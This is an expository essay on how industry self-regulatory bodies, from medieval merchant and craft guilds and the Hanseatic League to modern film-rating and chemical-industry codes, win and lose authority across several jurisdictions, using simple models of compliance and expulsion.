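# How industry self-regulatory bodies gain and lose authority across fragmented jurisdictions

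## Why firms and governments obey a private rule-maker

An industry self-regulatory body is a private organisation that sets rules for firms in its own trade and checks for breaches or punishes them. Guilds did this in medieval towns. Today such bodies supervise American stockbrokers and inspect nuclear power stations. *Self-regulation and Meta-regulation* (van Koten, 2018) also finds them in accounting, law, health care, education and charity. In 2026 the leading AI companies began planning one. Most of these bodies have no police or courts, and the strongest penalty they can impose by themselves is usually expulsion, yet firms often comply.

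In the United States, the film studios' trade association, the Motion Picture Association of America, runs the age-rating scheme for films. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, describe the board that assigns the ratings as wholly independent. No American law requires studios to submit their films. Studios submit them because many cinemas refuse unrated films, and cinemas refuse them partly because parents have come to look for the rating.

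When the same film goes to Australia, a government board classifies it again under Australian law. Australia is a separate jurisdiction, meaning a territory or group of people under one legal system. Jurisdictions are fragmented when the members of one body answer to several legal systems, none of which is above the others. This causes film studios little difficulty, since a distributor can print one rating on the American poster and another on the Australian one. Problems arise when one country punishes what the body requires, or when a firm can escape the body's authority by moving.

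A body has authority when others follow its rules without having to be persuaded or forced each time. In *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics*, Ian Hurd (1999) examined authority among states. States have no world government over them, so their position is roughly that of a firm dealing with an association that has no police. Hurd gives three reasons why anyone obeys a rule: fear of punishment, self-interest, and a belief that the rule ought to be obeyed. He calls that belief legitimacy, and a body becomes an authority for those who hold it. Brokers may hold this belief about their association while their customers do not, and neither fact settles whether the rules are just.

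Legitimacy matters to a private body because, as Hurd argues, a ruler who relies on fear has to pay for surveillance and can expect disobedience whenever nobody is looking. Hurd also concedes that nobody can directly observe an actor's motives. So a trade association's claim that its members comply out of conviction deserves some suspicion wherever compliance was also profitable.

### Members, governments and outsiders

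A self-regulatory body has to satisfy its members, who bear the cost of its rules; the governments where those members trade; and outsiders such as customers, neighbours and the competitors it excludes. Governments can forbid the body, tolerate it or recognise it, which means giving legal effect to its rules, certificates or decisions. Members can hurt the body by cheating or resigning, governments by legislating, and outsiders by ceasing to trust its badge or complaining to a government.

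Excluded competitors have the best grounds for complaint. A body that decides who may practise a trade can also keep the trade small and its prices high. Ogus (1997), in *Self-Regulation*, a survey of the economic literature, reports strong evidence that opticians, dry cleaners, lawyers and dentists earned more under self-regulation than their training and responsibilities could explain. The studies were less conclusive for architects and other medical professions. Robert Pitofsky gave the official American view in *Self Regulation and Antitrust*, a speech he made as chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. He warned that firms can use self-regulation to damage rivals "that they fear they cannot defeat in the marketplace". He said neither courts nor enforcement agencies would accept as legitimate a scheme designed to shut out innovative competitors. He added that courts and agencies should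 not let outdated readings of antitrust law block honest schemes.

*Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how to govern AI systems once they are in use, points out that an AI industry body could bind its members but not companies that don't join, or people who run or modify freely downloadable models on their own machines.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) fails the voluntary commitments of AI laboratories on legitimacy, because no democratic body authorised them, and on accountability, because the companies report on themselves. This judgement concerns whether people should accept the commitments, whereas Julia Black (2008), in *Constructing and contesting legitimacy and accountability in polycentric regulatory regimes*, examines whether and why people do accept a regulator. She uses three kinds of legitimacy that the sociologist Mark Suchman distinguished in 1995. Legitimacy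 is pragmatic when people think the organisation serves their interests, moral when they think its goals or procedures are right, and cognitive when they take it for granted as necessary or inevitable.

Acceptance of a film ratings board can be pragmatic, moral or cognitive. A studio's acceptance is pragmatic, because an unrated film sells fewer tickets. A parent's may be moral, based on a belief that someone ought to warn families. Most filmgoers' acceptance is cognitive, since they have probably never wondered whether ratings could be done differently. Black, following Suchman, ranks the three by how well they survive a scandal. Pragmatic acceptance is the most fragile, moral acceptance holds up better, and cognitive acceptance is the toughest but also the hardest for an organisation to produce deliberately.

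Different audiences can accept one body for different reasons without harm, as long as their demands are compatible. Black's example is the Forest Stewardship Council, whose label certifies timber from well-managed forests. Many shoppers want the label because they care about forests, and suppliers want it because the shoppers want it.

The demands often conflict, and the body then faces what Black calls a legitimacy dilemma, in which what it must do to win over one audience loses it the trust of another. The dispute is usually over seats on the governing board. Regulated firms want people from the trade or technical experts, while campaigners and governments want a much wider membership.

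Regulators that rely on powerful allies to extend their reach may also give up some control over their own affairs, or come under pressure to do so. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, wanted the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund to help enforce them. Neither institution would accept its blacklists of non-complying countries, so it gave them up. The International Accounting Standards Board, a private body, greatly extended its reach when the European Union wrote its standards into EU law. The EU and the United States then demanded a new monitoring body to oversee the foundation behind the board.

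Black's most pessimistic case is ICANN, the private organisation that coordinates internet domain names. It repeatedly changed its membership, structure and procedures to satisfy successive critics, and according to a 2005 study by Jonathan Koppell that she reports, it ended up with little legitimacy with anyone. Yet ICANN still coordinates domain names in 2026, so a body can apparently survive considerable distrust when nobody has a working substitute.

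Black admits that there was very little sustained research on how non-governmental regulators respond to conflicting demands, so her account is a set of reasoned hypotheses illustrated with cases. One hypothesis is that a regulator ignores people it does not depend on. Her example was the Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors from rich countries, which could refuse seats to India and China because it hardly needed them. The Committee admitted both in 2009, within about a year of her writing, but this arguably strengthens her hypothesis, since the financial crisis had made it much harder to write worldwide bank rules without them.

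### When obeying pays

Legitimacy aside, a firm can calculate whether obeying a rule is worth the money. Suppose that following the rule costs a member c a year and that membership is worth B a year, counting only what the firm would lose on expulsion. A member that obeys earns B − c every year. A member that cheats earns B a year until the body catches it, which happens with probability p each year. The body then expels it permanently, and from the next year on the firm earns O, which is what it can make by joining a rival body, moving abroad or trading without belonging to any body. The firm weights next year's income by d, so at d = 0.9 it values a hundred dollars next year the same as ninety today.

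A firm that obeys for ever has an income stream worth (B − c) / (1 − d). Call the value of cheating V. The cheat takes B now. Next year it is either still inside, with probability 1 − p and the same prospects as before, or outside for ever with O a year. So

V = B + d × [(1 − p)V + pO / (1 − d)]

Solving for V and comparing it with the value of obedience, obeying pays when

c ≤ (B − O) × dp / (1 − d + dp)

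B − O is what a firm loses each year if it is expelled. The fraction after it lies between zero and one, and reduces the threat of expulsion to account for the chance that a violation goes unpunished and for the firm's impatience.

If B = 100, d = 0.9 and p = 0.2, the fraction is 0.18 / 0.28, or about 0.64. With no outside option, the firm will therefore obey a rule costing up to 64 a year, including one that costs 40. If the body's inspectors become lax and p drops to 0.05, the limit falls to about 31, and the firm breaks the rule that costs 40 even though the penalty on paper has not changed.

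This illustration generously assumes that a firm that cheats keeps the whole of B until it is discovered, that expulsion is permanent, and that the figures stay the same from year to year. It also assumes that membership keeps its value however many others cheat, which cannot be quite right, because too much cheating eventually makes membership worthless. Finally, it assumes that firms care only about money, but a member who thinks the rule legitimate will bear a higher cost than the formula allows. Economic historians have used similar reasoning about repeated dealings to explain how medieval merchant guilds held rulers to their promises.

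At p = 0 the limit is zero, so a body that never expels anyone should get no costly obedience. King and Lenox studied a case close to this. In 1989 the American chemical industry's trade association adopted a code called Responsible Care, five years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Member firms assessed their own progress every year and submitted the result, signed by the chief executive. Nobody outside checked, and the association had expelled no one for breaking the code. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

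King and Lenox compared members with other chemical firms between 1987 and 1996, weighting each firm's emissions by toxicity. Firms that were dirtier relative to their sector were more likely to be members, and members cut their emissions no faster than non-members. In some estimates members cut them more slowly, but that gap was not statistically significant after accounting for lasting differences between firms. The statistical models explained only a small part of the variation, and members may have looked dirtier because they reported more carefully. The industry's total emissions fell by nearly half, but there is no sign that membership made a firm cleaner, which is roughly what the condition predicts for a rule without expulsions.

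The chemical case also shows why B is easy to overestimate. People who did not live near a plant hardly distinguished one chemical company from another, so each accident hurt the whole industry. *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*, a Tuck School of Business account of King's research, describes how the share prices of related companies dropped in the days after another company's accident, and how much smaller those drops became once Responsible Care had begun. The industry gained from this, but the gain was a weak means of discipline because a better reputation for chemicals in general also helps firms outside the association. The part of the benefit that an expelled firm would keep belongs in O, not B.

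### What several legal systems change

Firms can leave a self-regulatory body more easily when there are several legal systems. Suppose the firm from the earlier example could earn 60 a year after expulsion, either in another country or in a competing association. The highest compliance cost it would accept falls from 64 to about 26, so it breaks the rule that costs 40. To restore compliance through better benefits alone, the body would have to raise the value of membership from 100 to about 122.

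Ogus describes this as a general hazard wherever groups compete for members, because a trader may cheat in one group and then move to another. He also reports that groups respond with a form of mutual insurance against such people. If associations honour each other's expulsions, O falls again for everyone. Ogus and others still defend competition between bodies, since a body with rivals finds it harder to overcharge the public. But he adds that customers must be able to tell what each certificate is worth. Where they cannot, firms gain nothing by choosing the stricter body, and the result is a race to the bottom.

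Legal duties can also contradict one another. If the outside option is zero again and a foreign government fines the firm 30 a year for doing what the body demands, obedience costs 70. That is over the limit of 64, so the firm breaks the rule even if it believes in it completely. The body could restore compliance by catching 26 of every 100 cheats each year instead of 20. But even catching every cheat within the year would raise the limit only to 90, so no amount of checking can offset a foreign fine above 50 a year.

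The body can then exempt the members concerned or let each country have its own version of the rule. Responsible Care did the second as it spread abroad, and according to Black, regional bodies adapt the code to their own conditions. This lowers c, but members no longer share a single rule.

Rival governments can also offer recognition, which can strengthen or weaken the body. Suppose that the country which offered the firm an outside option of 60 now lets only members of the body trade there. O falls from 60 to 0 and the limit rises from 26 back to 64, without the body hiring any more inspectors. But another government can recognise a competing body or set up its own regulator, and so push O up again. Black observes in a note that a private regulator can borrow a state's legitimacy where that state has adopted its rules, but may have no such support in the next jurisdiction. Governments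 also attach conditions to recognition, as the EU and the United States did with the accounting standards board. If two governments attach contradictory conditions, the body faces Black's dilemma with legal force on both sides, and must choose between the governments or split.

### What a government gets out of it

Ogus gives the economic case for letting a trade govern itself. People in the trade know the work, so they write rules and spot breaches at lower cost than officials could. They can change informal rules quickly, and firms deal more openly with regulators they trust. The trade also pays for its own regulation, whereas taxpayers would pay for a public agency. Bowen (2019) restates the argument that self-regulation costs less, but notes mounting evidence that industry-led schemes too often fail to solve the problems they were set up to address.

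A self-regulatory body that saves a government money is of little use if it only pretends to enforce its rules. Ogus found that self-regulators in advertising and on commodity exchanges enforced their rules aggressively only when they saw a threat of public intervention. Van Koten examines how such a threat works, starting with a 2005 model by DeMarzo and colleagues. In the model, a financial agent invests a customer's money and only the agent knows the result, so the agent is tempted to report a poor result falsely and keep the difference. To prevent this, either someone investigates reports of poor results, or the customer promises the agent a large enough share of good results to make honest reporting more profitable.

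Agents prefer the large share, so a private regulator that serves them will investigate very little unless pushed. A government that serves the customers wants more investigation but pays more for each one. In the model, the government sees how much the private regulator investigates and makes up the shortfall, so the total is the same whatever the regulator does. The agents are therefore better off when their own regulator does all of it cheaply, because expensive government investigations would drive customers away. As a result, the government never has to investigate anyone.

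Van Koten then changes one assumption, so that the government hears the body announce a standard and can learn only afterwards whether the body kept to it. The body now gains by announcing more than it intends to do, and in the end it leaves all the investigating to the government, the expensive outcome everyone wanted to avoid. Laboratory experiments in which people played these roles for money produced the same result, though they don't show how a real association would behave. Under van Koten's remedy, the government need only check that the body does what it announced. Even that is probably harder when several governments are involved, since a state has little power to inspect the books of an association based in another country.

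A government tolerates a private rule-maker while the body keeps order more cheaply than the state could, but it still expects the body to obey the law. King and Lenox point out that antitrust rules often restrict the penalties an association may impose on its members, because competitors that agree to punish one of their number can look much like a cartel. The expulsions that make members obey may therefore expose the association to legal challenge.

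### Four ways to lose authority

Members may leave when the advantage of membership over the alternatives (B − O) shrinks because a rival body opens or a foreign market becomes more attractive. Departures can then lead to more departures, since each one makes the badge less useful to the remaining firms and gives them more reason to leave.

The state has reason to take over when the private body no longer saves it money or when officials stop believing the body's reports. Van Koten's model includes a less visible takeover, in which the body survives and announces standards while the government does all the inspecting.

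A court or a new law may forbid what the body does, sometimes suddenly. This can happen even when members and customers are content, because a judge hearing an excluded competitor's case does not need to ask whether the members like their association. In fragmented jurisdictions, one country's court may be enough to stop the practice if the members cannot do without that country's market.

The rules may also survive while nobody follows them. This ending is the hardest to notice from outside, because the organisation keeps its offices, logo and conferences. Around 2000 the American chemical association still had about 180 member firms and over a hundred recommended management practices. But some industry leaders were saying publicly that the results had been disappointing, and the association had begun to move towards outside verification.

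## Merchant and craft guilds, about 1050 to 1800

The guilds of medieval Europe are among the earliest self-regulatory bodies with records good enough for historians to debate. A merchant guild was an association of traders, usually from one town. A craft guild brought together the masters of one trade, such as weaving or shoemaking. From the thirteenth century, people in most European towns needed a licence from the relevant guild to trade or practise a craft. Guilds could fine and expel their members, but their rules had no legal force outside the town, and travelling merchants came under a different ruler in every port.

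### Why a ruler robs merchants one at a time

A foreign merchant in a medieval port had little protection beyond the local ruler's word. In or shortly before 1241, a Flemish merchant in Boston, a port in eastern England, accused an English trader of not repaying a loan. English merchants broke into the Flemings' lodgings, dragged out the lender and five others, beat them and put them in the stocks, and robbed the rest. Rulers knew this was bad for business. Edward I complained in 1283 that many merchants were staying away from England because their property was not safe there. But a ruler who promises safety to attract merchants is tempted to break the promise once they have arrived with their goods. Economists call this a commitment problem, because the ruler would gain if merchants believed him but they have good reason not to.

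Avner Greif, Paul Milgrom and Barry Weingast proposed in 1994 that merchant guilds solved this problem. Greif (2006) restated the model with more of the history in *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*. Suppose a ruler can seize goods worth 50 from a merchant who would otherwise pay him 2 a year in tax. The ruler values each year's income at 0.9 times the previous year's. The merchant's future tax is then worth 2 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9), or 18, so a ruler who expects to lose only this merchant gains 32 by robbing him. If a friend of the victim also stays away, the ruler loses 36, which is still less than 50. If a third merchant joins them, the ruler loses 54, and the robbery is no longer profitable.

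Each merchant's position weakens as a port's trade grows. A merchant in a quiet port may sell cloth that nobody else brings, but in a busy port others can serve most of his customers if he leaves, so the ruler loses little tax. If losing one merchant now costs the ruler only 1 a year, his future trade is worth 9 to the ruler, and it takes six boycotters to protect the merchant.

In the formal model, trade grows until its total value is as high as it can be, at which point one merchant more or less makes no difference to the total. The ruler therefore loses nothing in later years by cheating a few merchants, and he saves the cost of protecting them today. This is true however much he values the future, because the future loss is zero. It is also true if each victim warns a fixed number of friends, because a few victims have only a few friends and other traders can replace them all.

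A boycott by everyone is different, because it costs the ruler all his tax from trade. Write t for the tax and k for the cost of protection, both per unit of trade. A ruler who withholds protection saves k once and loses t − k in every later year. With next year's income weighted by d, honesty pays when

k ≤ (t − k) × d / (1 − d), which simplifies to k ≤ d × t

At d = 0.9, a ruler will protect merchants even if it costs him up to nine-tenths of his tax revenue, as long as he expects all of them to leave if he doesn't.

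Merchants needed an organisation to make the threat of a boycott believable. News travelled slowly, and it was often unclear whether a ruler had robbed a merchant or lawfully fined him, so somebody had to hear the complaint, judge it and announce the boycott. In 1261, merchants from Ghent, Ypres, Douai, Cambrai and Dixmude who bought English wool agreed not to deal with any English seller who had cheated one of them and refused to make amends. They appointed a man in each town to judge grievances.

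Even so, merchants may ignore a boycott. Once most of them have left, goods are scarce in the port and those who stay can charge more. The ruler also has good reason to treat them well, since each now matters to his income. In the example, if one of the three boycotters accepts an invitation to return, the ruler has kept 50 and lost only 36. The guild must therefore punish members who go back.

Guilds could do so because they controlled trading privileges at home. Members often had the sole right to sell retail in their town and paid none of its tolls, and a merchant lost both privileges if the guild expelled him. These privileges were the membership benefit in the condition for obedience given earlier. Under Flemish rules of 1240, a merchant of Ypres or Douai who defied the guild could no longer sell, lodge, eat or ship his wool with the other merchants, and anyone who broke this ban paid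 five shillings.

In Genoa the city government, rather than a guild, imposed and enforced trade embargoes. It declared one on Tabriz, in Persia, after the city's ruler confiscated the goods of many Genoese in 1340. Three years later a Genoese merchant named Tommaso Gentile fell ill in the Pamir mountains on his way to China. He left his goods with his companions and took the shortest road home, which ran through Tabriz. His father had to defend him before Genoa's board of overseas trade. The board acquitted him on the grounds that the illness was an act of God and that he had carried no merchandise.

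### Embargoes in Sicily and Flanders

Around 1050 the Muslim ruler of Sicily began charging the Maghribi traders, a community of Jewish merchants, a tariff of 10 per cent rather than the 5 per cent that Islamic law prescribed. They sent their goods to Tunisia instead, and after a year he dropped the extra tariff. This supports the claim that collective boycotts work, but it is weak evidence that merchants needed a guild, because the Maghribis had no formal organisation. They hardly needed one in this case, since the tariff fell on all of them, nobody had to spread the news or judge a dispute, and a rival port was within reach. The model leaves out rival ports, on the argument that merchants from one region could not usually move unless the traders they came to meet from other regions moved too.

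The German Hansa, or Hanseatic League, was a network of north German trading towns that usually followed Lübeck's lead. Historians' counts of its members range from about 70 to 200. Its merchants kept offices called Kontore in London, Bruges, Bergen and Novgorod, where they lived under their own elders and law. Any German merchant who arrived could join the local Kontor, but the Kontor was weak because it had no power over a member's business in his home town.

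In 1280 the Germans in Bruges, together with most of the city's other foreign merchants, moved their trade to nearby Aardenburg in protest at repeated ill-treatment. Bruges agreed to new terms two years later, which it honoured for the Italians and Spaniards but not for the Germans. Greif attributes the difference to how the merchants were organised. The Kontor could give orders only to Germans who were in Bruges, so in a new boycott others could have come from home to take their places.

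The towns themselves soon acted together. In 1284, after Norwegians had plundered a German ship, they stopped exports of grain, flour, vegetables and beer to Norway and posted ships in the Danish straits to catch smugglers. A chronicler reports that famine forced the Norwegians to make amends. When Bremen refused to join the blockade, the other towns shut its merchants out of every Kontor. The Germans boycotted Bruges again from 1307 to 1309, this time alone, and the city gave in and kept its promises for decades.

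By the 1350s the League and Bruges were quarrelling over damage that German merchants had suffered in Flanders during the war between England and France, which Bruges refused to pay for. In 1356 the League's general assembly, the Diet, took control of the Bruges Kontor, and in 1358 it declared an embargo on Flanders, with permanent exclusion for any town or merchant that broke it. According to Museumsfernsehen's video *Proclamation of the Trade Boycott of Flanders*, this was the first time the delegates called themselves "towns of the German Hanse". Bruges tried to split the towns by offering privileges to Cologne, a member, and Kampen, which was not. Kampen accepted, but Cologne refused. Grain ran short in Flanders, and by the summer of 1360 the Flemings had accepted almost all the League's demands.

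On this account the Germans did better each time their organisation became stronger, as the model predicts. However, there are only a few embargoes to compare, and Greif concentrates on conflicts that were followed by a change in organisation. The motives are also open to dispute. Schulte Beerbühl, in *Networks of the Hanseatic League*, says that the merchants moved to Aardenburg in 1280 to protest against privileges that the count of Flanders had given to other foreigners. If that is right, the Germans were at least partly seeking an advantage over their competitors.

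### Did the threat of expulsion hold the boycotts together?

In *On the Enforcement of Trade Embargoes by the Merchant Guilds*, von der Fehr and Harbord (2018) present the strongest challenge to the role of punishment in enforcing embargoes. They point out that Bremen, expelled from the Hanseatic League in 1284, did not ask to return until 1358. It traded successfully for those 74 years through its own connections and privileges in Scandinavia, Flanders and England. No other town was ever expelled for refusing to join an embargo. When the Prussian towns stayed out of the embargo of Flanders in 1388, the League chose not to punish them.

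Expelling individuals worked no better. Christian Kolmer, a merchant whom the League expelled for evading its rules on English duties, quickly became an English subject, went on trading and made trouble for his former colleagues. The historian Philippe Dollinger called exclusion a "two-edged weapon" because those excluded could keep trading at the members' expense.

Von der Fehr and Harbord think that demands for compensation kept merchants from breaking boycotts instead. Suppose a hundred merchants each pay the ruler 2 a year, and he seizes 50 from one of them. The guild announces that nobody will return until he repays the 50. If he does, he regains an income of 200 a year. A merchant who breaks the boycott offers him only 2 a year, so the ruler gains more by robbing that merchant too and then settling with the guild, which will not boycott him again on behalf of a boycott-breaker. Merchants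 can foresee this, so they stay away voluntarily, even though most of them will receive none of the compensation.

Unlike the 1994 model, this gives the ruler a way to end the boycott. Without that option, a ruler who is short of trade has good reason to treat a returning merchant well. The argument holds only if few merchants break the boycott. If enough do so to bring in a good income by themselves, the ruler may prefer to keep them and never settle.

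There is plenty of evidence that merchants demanded compensation. City accounts record ten payments by Bruges to German merchants between 1360 and 1498, totaling about 46,500 Flemish pounds. They include 11,100 for confiscated goods in 1392 and 8,000 for the murder of Germans at Sluis in 1438. But the towns that ignored embargoes are a problem for this theory too. In 1388 Bruges granted the Prussians special concessions rather than robbing them, and they traded throughout. Cologne sold wine in Flanders in open defiance of the 1451 embargo. Compensation may explain why a lone merchant stayed at home, but a whole town could be worth a ruler's protection, and such towns broke the League's boycotts.

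Cologne's exclusion was the only one that clearly hurt. In the summer of 1468 Danish vessels seized seven English ships in the strait between Denmark and Sweden. Edward IV suspected the League of favouring the attack, so he imprisoned its merchants in London and confiscated their goods. He argued that the League was a single body whose members were liable for one another's offences. Lübeck's legal officer replied that the League had no common property, treasury, seal or council, and no means of forcing a town to carry out its decisions (Rainer Postel, *London: The Forgotten Hanseatic City*, 2007).

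Postel considers the reply correct but deliberately evasive, since the League avoided telling anyone exactly which towns belonged to it. Its members traded under many rulers, and this vagueness made it hard for any king to hold all of them responsible for what one had done. The same looseness meant that the League could punish a disobedient town only by excluding it.

Cologne made its own arrangement with Edward IV of England. The League excluded the town in 1471 and, led by Danzig and Lübeck, fought a naval war against England. The peace of 1474 restored the League's privileges in London and ended Cologne's special standing there, and the town rejoined in 1476. Von der Fehr and Harbord do not count this case, because Cologne had not refused to join an embargo. It had, however, made a separate deal with a hostile ruler, much as embargo-breakers did. Bremen could withstand exclusion because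 it had good privileges abroad. Cologne's alternative to membership depended on Edward and disappeared when he made peace with the League.

### Security or monopoly

Dessí and Ogilvie (2004), in *The Political Economy of Merchant Guilds*, doubt that guilds arose to protect anyone from rulers. Most merchant guilds were local. They date from the tenth and eleventh centuries, whereas the first datable merchant colonies abroad are from the early twelfth, and most guilds never founded one. The 1994 model doesn't fit a local guild, because merchants could hardly boycott the town in which they lived. Local guilds did have a monopoly, for which they paid the ruler.

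In Dessí and Ogilvie's model, a ruler wants to tax trade but cannot see how good business is. If a market can yield 100 in tax in a good year and 60 in a bad one, and the two are equally likely, an honest collector would bring in 80 a year on average. But the collector, who knows which kind of year it is, can report a bad year every time, hand over 60, and keep whatever he gains in the good years or share it with the merchants. The ruler could sell the right to collect the tax for its full value, but collectors were seldom rich enough to pay in advance.

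Merchants could pay if they pooled their money. The ruler therefore gives a group of them a monopoly and exempts them from other taxes. They pay him 20 at the start of the year and 60 at the end, so he gets his 80 in good and bad years alike. Customers lose in the most plausible version of the model, because the guild charges the full monopoly price in good years, when a tax rate fixed for bad years would have kept prices lower. They are no worse off if the collector could set any rate he liked, because his taxes would have raised prices just as much. Dessí and Ogilvie think this rarely happened, since rulers generally fixed the rates themselves.

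The documents fit this account well. Guild charters across Europe granted exclusive rights and toll exemptions, and guilds gave rulers payments, loans and gifts in return. Greif had asked why powerful rulers would help foreign merchants organise if guilds were only cartels. Dessí and Ogilvie answer that rulers also sold privileges to foreign guilds, usually over the local guild's objections.

The same event can support both sides. Greif cites an attack by Pisan merchants on the Genoese quarter of Constantinople in 1162 as an example of the dangers that made protection necessary. Ogilvie, in *The Economics of Guilds*, notes that the attackers were themselves a merchant guild, and that about a thousand Pisans attacked three hundred Genoese and looted goods worth 30,000 bezants (Byzantine gold coins).

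It is harder to show that guilds made trade safer overall. One of Greif's best figures is for Genoa's trade with North Africa, which had never exceeded 500 lire a year before a fifteen-year security agreement in 1161 and rose to 1,057 after it. Customs duty fell only slightly, so security probably mattered more. But Greif says in a note that the agreement held because Genoa and the North African ruler were political allies, so the rise in trade is weak evidence for guilds. Ogilvie adds that the counts of Champagne protected all merchants who came to their fairs, whether or not they belonged to a guild, and that the fairs became western Europe's most important trading centres.

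The evidence for monopoly is stronger, particularly for later periods. In 1370 the League obtained exclusive rights over the herring fairs of Skåne, in what is now southern Sweden. English and Dutch merchants then came less often, and the fairs shrank. When the Norwegian crown began to reduce the League's privileges in Bergen after 1440, Dutch merchants arrived and trade grew. Greif himself accepts that the League, once secure, crushed rival groups of traders whether or not they were more efficient. So a guild may have first used discipline among its members to win them safety, and later used it to shut out competitors.

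### When kings backed their own merchants

An embargo threatens a ruler who depends on the merchants' taxes and cannot replace that income. From the fifteenth century, the Hanseatic League increasingly dealt with rulers who had other sources of income and merchants of their own to promote.

In 1435 English merchants wanted the same rights in the Prussian ports that Germans enjoyed in London. Danzig refused to discuss it, and the Hanseatic League closed its London office and declared an embargo on England. Cologne and the towns around the Zuiderzee, in the Low Countries, ignored the embargo. The grand master of the Teutonic Knights, who ruled Prussia, let six large English ships in to trade. Heinrich Vorrath, the mayor of Danzig and one of the League's two negotiators, concluded that the League's unity would not last, and he exceeded his instructions by offering to discuss English rights in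 Prussia. The assembly in Lübeck could not overrule the towns' separate lords or trading interests.

Novgorod had been a self-governing trading city, vulnerable to embargoes, until Ivan III of Moscow annexed it in the 1470s. In 1494 he closed the League's office there, arrested the merchants and seized their goods. Losing the German trade would have badly hurt a merchant city, but Ivan ruled a large territory and could bear the loss more easily. The office reopened twenty years later but never recovered its importance. Ivan's grandson, Ivan the Terrible, welcomed an English expedition that reached northern Russia by sea in 1553. Tim Connell, who introduced the lectures in which Postel spoke, says the tsar wanted a counterweight to the League's control of trade.

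The English crown meanwhile turned against the League in London, where its privileges had long annoyed the city's own guilds. The government revoked those privileges in 1551, though the League's merchants remained for decades more. The main beneficiaries were the Merchant Adventurers, a company of English cloth exporters with a royal charter. Other English companies would soon trade in Asia under similar charters.

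The dispute over the Merchant Adventurers also showed how divided the German towns were. Hamburg let them settle in 1567, against the League's wishes, because their cloth brought it business. The League got Hamburg to end the arrangement after ten years, and the English moved on to other German ports. In 1597 the League persuaded Emperor Rudolf II to expel them from the Holy Roman Empire, to which most of its towns belonged. Elizabeth I responded in 1598 by expelling the Hanseatic merchants from the Steelyard, their London office. The English were back in Hamburg by 1611. The League had needed the emperor's help to discipline its own members, and even he could not keep Hamburg closed to the English when its council wanted them there.

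Historians emphasize different causes of the League's decline. Greif argues that merchants needed the League less because states now negotiated and retaliated for them. Schulte Beerbühl puts more weight on the League's growing exclusivity and formality, which made trading within it more expensive, and on the changes in European trade that followed the discovery of America. *Fair Trade a Look at the Hanseatic League* (2015) describes disagreement over trade with outsiders, which Cologne encouraged and Danzig was much less keen on. It also describes a new rule that admitted only merchants born in a member town.

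These explanations are compatible. Each time a foreign king withdrew a privilege, membership became worth less to a town, while embargoes cost the town as much as before. In a German essay on the League's last period, Postel reports that people in Hamburg were already saying in 1547 that the League was not worth a farthing. Lübeck, Hamburg and Bremen formed a closer alliance in 1630, and the League's last general assembly met in 1669.

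### Craft guilds and the promise of quality

Craft guilds dealt mostly with rulers at home and justified their monopolies to the public by the quality of their members' work. A buyer often cannot judge a piece of cloth or a silver cup before using it. If bad work sells for the same price as good work, honest craftsmen lose money. A guild could in principle solve this by training its members, inspecting their goods and putting a seal on what passed.

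The economic historian Stephan Epstein made the best-known modern case for craft guilds in a 1998 article that focused mainly on training. An apprentice costs his master money in the first years and repays him in the later ones, so a master will teach him properly only if the apprentice can't leave as soon as he is useful. A guild that admitted only people who had completed their term gave apprentices a reason to stay. This would produce more skilled craftsmen and let customers treat a master's title as a sign of skill. Epstein also argued that guilds helped new techniques spread, because trained journeymen travelled from town to town.

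Ogilvie disputes nearly all of this. Guild masters had an interest in admitting their own sons and anyone who could pay, and admission records show that they did. In the Paris goldsmiths' guild in the mid-eighteenth century, fewer than half of new masters had come through an apprenticeship. A third were masters' sons who had not served one, and a quarter had bought or received special privileges. Among the ribbon-makers of Rouen, fewer than a tenth had been apprentices. Ogilvie also finds that guilds usually fined bad work too lightly to deter it. In 1660 a German guild inspector complained that cloth was sealed very badly and that anyone who mentioned it made enemies.

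Inspectors could also use quality rules to keep prices up. In 1661 a German weavers' guild refused to seal the cloth of one of its members, Jacob Zeyher, complaining that he made "absolutely terrible cloths, but sells them very cheap". Zeyher replied that his customers in Offenburg wanted such cloth. The guild seems to have objected to the low price as much as to the poor quality.

According to Ogilvie, Epstein held that guild monopolies were too poorly enforced to do much economic harm. Ogilvie answers that people paid heavily to join guilds or get around their rules. The grocers' guild in sixteenth-century Paris, for example, charged a journeyman about nine years' wages to become a master. Epstein's point also weakens his own case, since a guild that could not keep unlicensed competitors out of its market probably could not guarantee the quality of what was sold there either.

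Epstein and Ogilvie also disagreed about the people whom guilds kept out. Most guilds barred women and Jews, among others. Epstein argued that such prejudice was universal, so the guilds made little difference. Ogilvie replies that where guilds were weak or absent, employers and customers ignored the prejudice when it suited them, and that guilds fought women and Jews working without a licence because customers were willing to hire them.

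Ogilvie's most useful evidence comes from comparing the same craft in different places. Linen weaving, lace-making and ribbon-making had guilds in many regions of Germany, Italy and Spain and none in many parts of England and the Low Countries. Some trades without guilds, such as Venetian lace-making, were known for fine work. The West Riding of Yorkshire developed the most successful woollen industry in eighteenth-century Europe by making cheap cloth that merchants inspected themselves when they bought it.

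These comparisons show that a trade could operate without a guild. They don't prove that guilds caused the failures of places that had them, because Yorkshire and Württemberg, for example, differed in many other ways. Some of the testimony is also biased. A merchant in Thuringia who declared in 1681 that guild weavers "did not know how to do anything" was explaining why he bought from villagers, who probably charged less. Ogilvie accepts that some guild masters invented new techniques. Still, there is little evidence that guild seals were a reliable sign of quality for buyers.

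### Work beyond the town's reach

A town guild's monopoly usually ended at or just beyond the town's boundary. A merchant who disliked the guild's prices could take raw wool to villagers, pay them to spin and weave it at home, and sell the cloth elsewhere. The guild could ask the authorities to stop him, but where several towns did business in the same countryside, none could enforce its own rules there. The countryside therefore gave both merchants and weavers an outside option. Guild membership also became less valuable to the masters who stayed, because they had to compete with village prices.

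This happened first in the Low Countries and England. By the sixteenth century, Hondschoote, a rural district in Flanders, had tens of thousands of textile workers and traders who belonged to no guild. Its cloth sold all over Europe and displaced cloth from the Flemish towns. Amsterdam refused to allow merchant guilds, and Leiden, the largest Dutch textile town, abolished its craft guilds.

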